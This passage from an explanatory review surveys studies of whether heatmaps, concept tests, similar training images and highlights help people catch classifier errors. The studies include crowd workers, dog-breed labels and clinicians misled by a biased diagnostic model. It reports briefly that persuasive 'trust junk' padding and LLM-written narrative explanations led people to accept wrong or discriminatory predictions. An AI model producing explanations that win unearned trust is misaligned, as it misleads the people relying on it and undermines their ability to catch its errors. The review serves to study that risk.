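| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed classifier, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't already suspect the cue. However, the heatmaps seem to have caused some doubt even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifier a 4, while those who saw heatmaps gave it a 3, and both groups gave the sound classifier a 4. Still, a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop anyone from deploying a classifier.

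Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that this way of testing explanations has serious weaknesses and that some explanations do contain information about unknown cues, though new techniques are needed to use it. Their reply is more about what the heatmaps contain than what people notice in them, so it does not overturn the ratings of the 200 participants.

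The students in the husky study had a much better chance of spotting the wrong cue than these participants did, because snow was visible in the photographs and the classifier's two mistakes all but showed that it relied on snow. Even a visible cue can go unnoticed if the tool divides the image badly, as happened with the identification codes on scanned documents.

Persuasive padding around the evidence may matter too. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations with three different amounts of padding in a crowd experiment, and found that the padding led people to support a model that discriminated by race or gender.

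### Testing for cues without a display

Some newer work tests for bad cues directly instead of relying on people to notice them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that average accuracy doesn't reveal such cues, because the test data often contain them too.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore examines training texts that contain a suspected cue but belong to a different class from the one the cue suggests. It checks whether the classifier gives these texts the suggested class more often than it does texts of the same class without the cue. For example, a classifier might label as "Atheism" 20 of 50 posts about Christianity that contain "Posting" (40%), but only 25 of 500 that don't (5%). The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives z = 8.6, far more than chance would explain.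 *UNMASK* then tests the cues that pass this check on specially edited texts.

The first step is weakest for the strongest cues, because they have the fewest exceptions. In the real newsgroup data, only about 1% of the posts containing "Posting" were about Christianity. These made up roughly two in every thousand of all posts, so the first step would rely on a handful of texts.

This method tests cues that are already on a list. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a language model instead proposes several possible biases in an image classifier. It writes code for an experiment and uses the scores to revise its hypotheses until repeated experiments support one of them. A typical conclusion would be that a dog classifier scores white dogs higher than other dogs, which highlighted patches can't show.

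### Accepting or rejecting a single label

People who use a classifier have to decide whether to accept each of its answers. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 members of the public in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each participant saw 30 photographs with the label and confidence score from the network ResNet-34, and said whether the label was correct. Half saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and half saw photographs of dog breeds.

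One group for each type of photograph saw nothing more. The others also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the label the highest score
- a map of the main object, drawn by a program that never ran the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the same label

| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
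| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made no significant difference, and people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM. On dog images, extremal perturbation and similar images each made people perform significantly worse.

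Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any of the dog groups, because two thirds of the labels were wrong. The researchers had used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and photographs that they had subtly altered to fool the network. Even with the aids, people accepted too many wrong labels.

One photograph suggests why similar images worked better for ImageNet. The network had labelled a bee eater as a "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label. The three similar training images showed real lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern is clearly different. But when the network confused two similar dog breeds, the training images looked so much like the photograph that they made the wrong label seem correct.

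Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for an ordinary mix of unaltered photographs, most of them labeled correctly. The baseline, a program that accepted every label above a certain confidence score, was right 80.8% of the time on ImageNet. People who saw only the label and the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and the best group with a heatmap reached 88.8%, which is one of the clearest positive results for heatmaps.

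However, the benefit probably did not come from learning about the classifier, because the map of the main object also helped and it contained no information about the classifier. That map may have drawn people's attention to the right part of a cluttered photograph, or made them more suspicious, since people who saw it rejected more labels than the others did.

On ordinary dog photographs, people who were shown confidence scores did worse than the program alone, whether or not they also saw heatmaps. Only people who were shown similar images did slightly better than the program, at 82.9% against 81.1%. Most participants couldn't tell one breed from another, so they could rarely improve on the program's decisions.

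Even machine-learning researchers did worse with heatmaps than with similar training images. On a mix of natural and altered ImageNet photographs, five researchers who knew Grad-CAM well averaged 68.0% with its heatmaps, while six others who were shown similar training images averaged 76.7%. With so few people, the difference is only suggestive.

A larger study, HIVE (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), had similar results. Nearly 1,000 people were shown Grad-CAM heatmaps or explanations built into the network itself, as in prototype networks. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell them apart.

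### Highlighted words and advice

Highlights are more likely to help with text, because readers can check a highlighted word against the sentence around it. Nguyen and colleagues list several studies in which highlights or feature weights made people more accurate, for example at judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting fake reviews and answering quiz-like questions. They also cite a study of house prices in which feature weights helped little and sometimes did harm.

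Such gains need to be compared with what people achieve when they see only the AI's answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues made this comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase the improvement. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

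How much harm this does depends on the AI. Suppose people sort messages into complaints and other messages with an AI's help, and switch to the other class whenever they reject its answer. Highlights raise their acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 65%. (The numbers are invented.)

| The AI is right | People's accuracy without highlights | With highlights |
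|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 76% | 79% |
| 60% of the time | 72% | 68% |

The highlights improve people's accuracy with the better AI, even though people catch only 35% of its mistakes with highlights, compared with 60% without them. The same change in behaviour makes people less accurate with the worse AI. A trial that reports only average accuracy can therefore make highlights look helpful when they have made people worse at catching errors.

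### Doctors with a biased model

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with both a good and a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

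Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% compared with no AI. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. The 4.4% gain comes from predictions and explanations together, so it doesn't show what the explanations contributed.

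The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This makes the failure striking, because the clinicians had the medical knowledge to reject that evidence, much as the crowd workers could reject the word "Posting".

One likely reason for the difference is that the crowd workers and the husky students had to judge a classifier, and compared several of its explanations to do so, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. A reader who sees an odd highlight in one case can easily dismiss it as a quirk of the display, and a busy reader may never ask what it implies about the model.

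### Recent trials

In medicine, a good prediction tends to help, but adding a heatmap tends to make little further difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to be statistically significant.

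*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found a larger gain. The model explained its predictions through named concepts that the experts could correct. The experts were right 81.7% of the time when they also saw heatmaps and 75% of the time when they didn't. This difference could still be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.09 on a one-sided test, which makes a gain easier to confirm than a two-sided test does.

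*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from that of its explanation. Participants solved visual logic puzzles alone, then saw the answer of an AI they knew was right about 76% of the time, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap made by covering parts of the puzzle. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation, which brought no further gain in accuracy.

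Written explanations can also have the effect that Bansal and colleagues found. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when a language model explained its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. These explanations were passages of prose, so the effect may differ in size for highlights.

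### When explanations do help

Explanations don't always make people more likely to accept an AI's advice. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely less on wrong advice, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered trust. They also describe an experiment in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse afterwards, without the AI.

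In most of the successful experiments, readers could check the evidence themselves. They could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism or that a bird lacks a lorikeet's colours. But someone who doesn't know what a dog breed's ears should look like can't check a highlighted ear. They can only take the highlight as a sign that the AI used a sensible part of the image, and it also does that for many of its wrong answers.

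Checking the answer with the explanation also has to take less work than solving the problem from scratch. If a highlighted phrase such as "refused my refund" is enough to show whether a message is a complaint, a clerk can verify the answer in a second. A heatmap over a logic puzzle saves no work, because people still have to find the rule themselves to tell whether the AI's answer is right.
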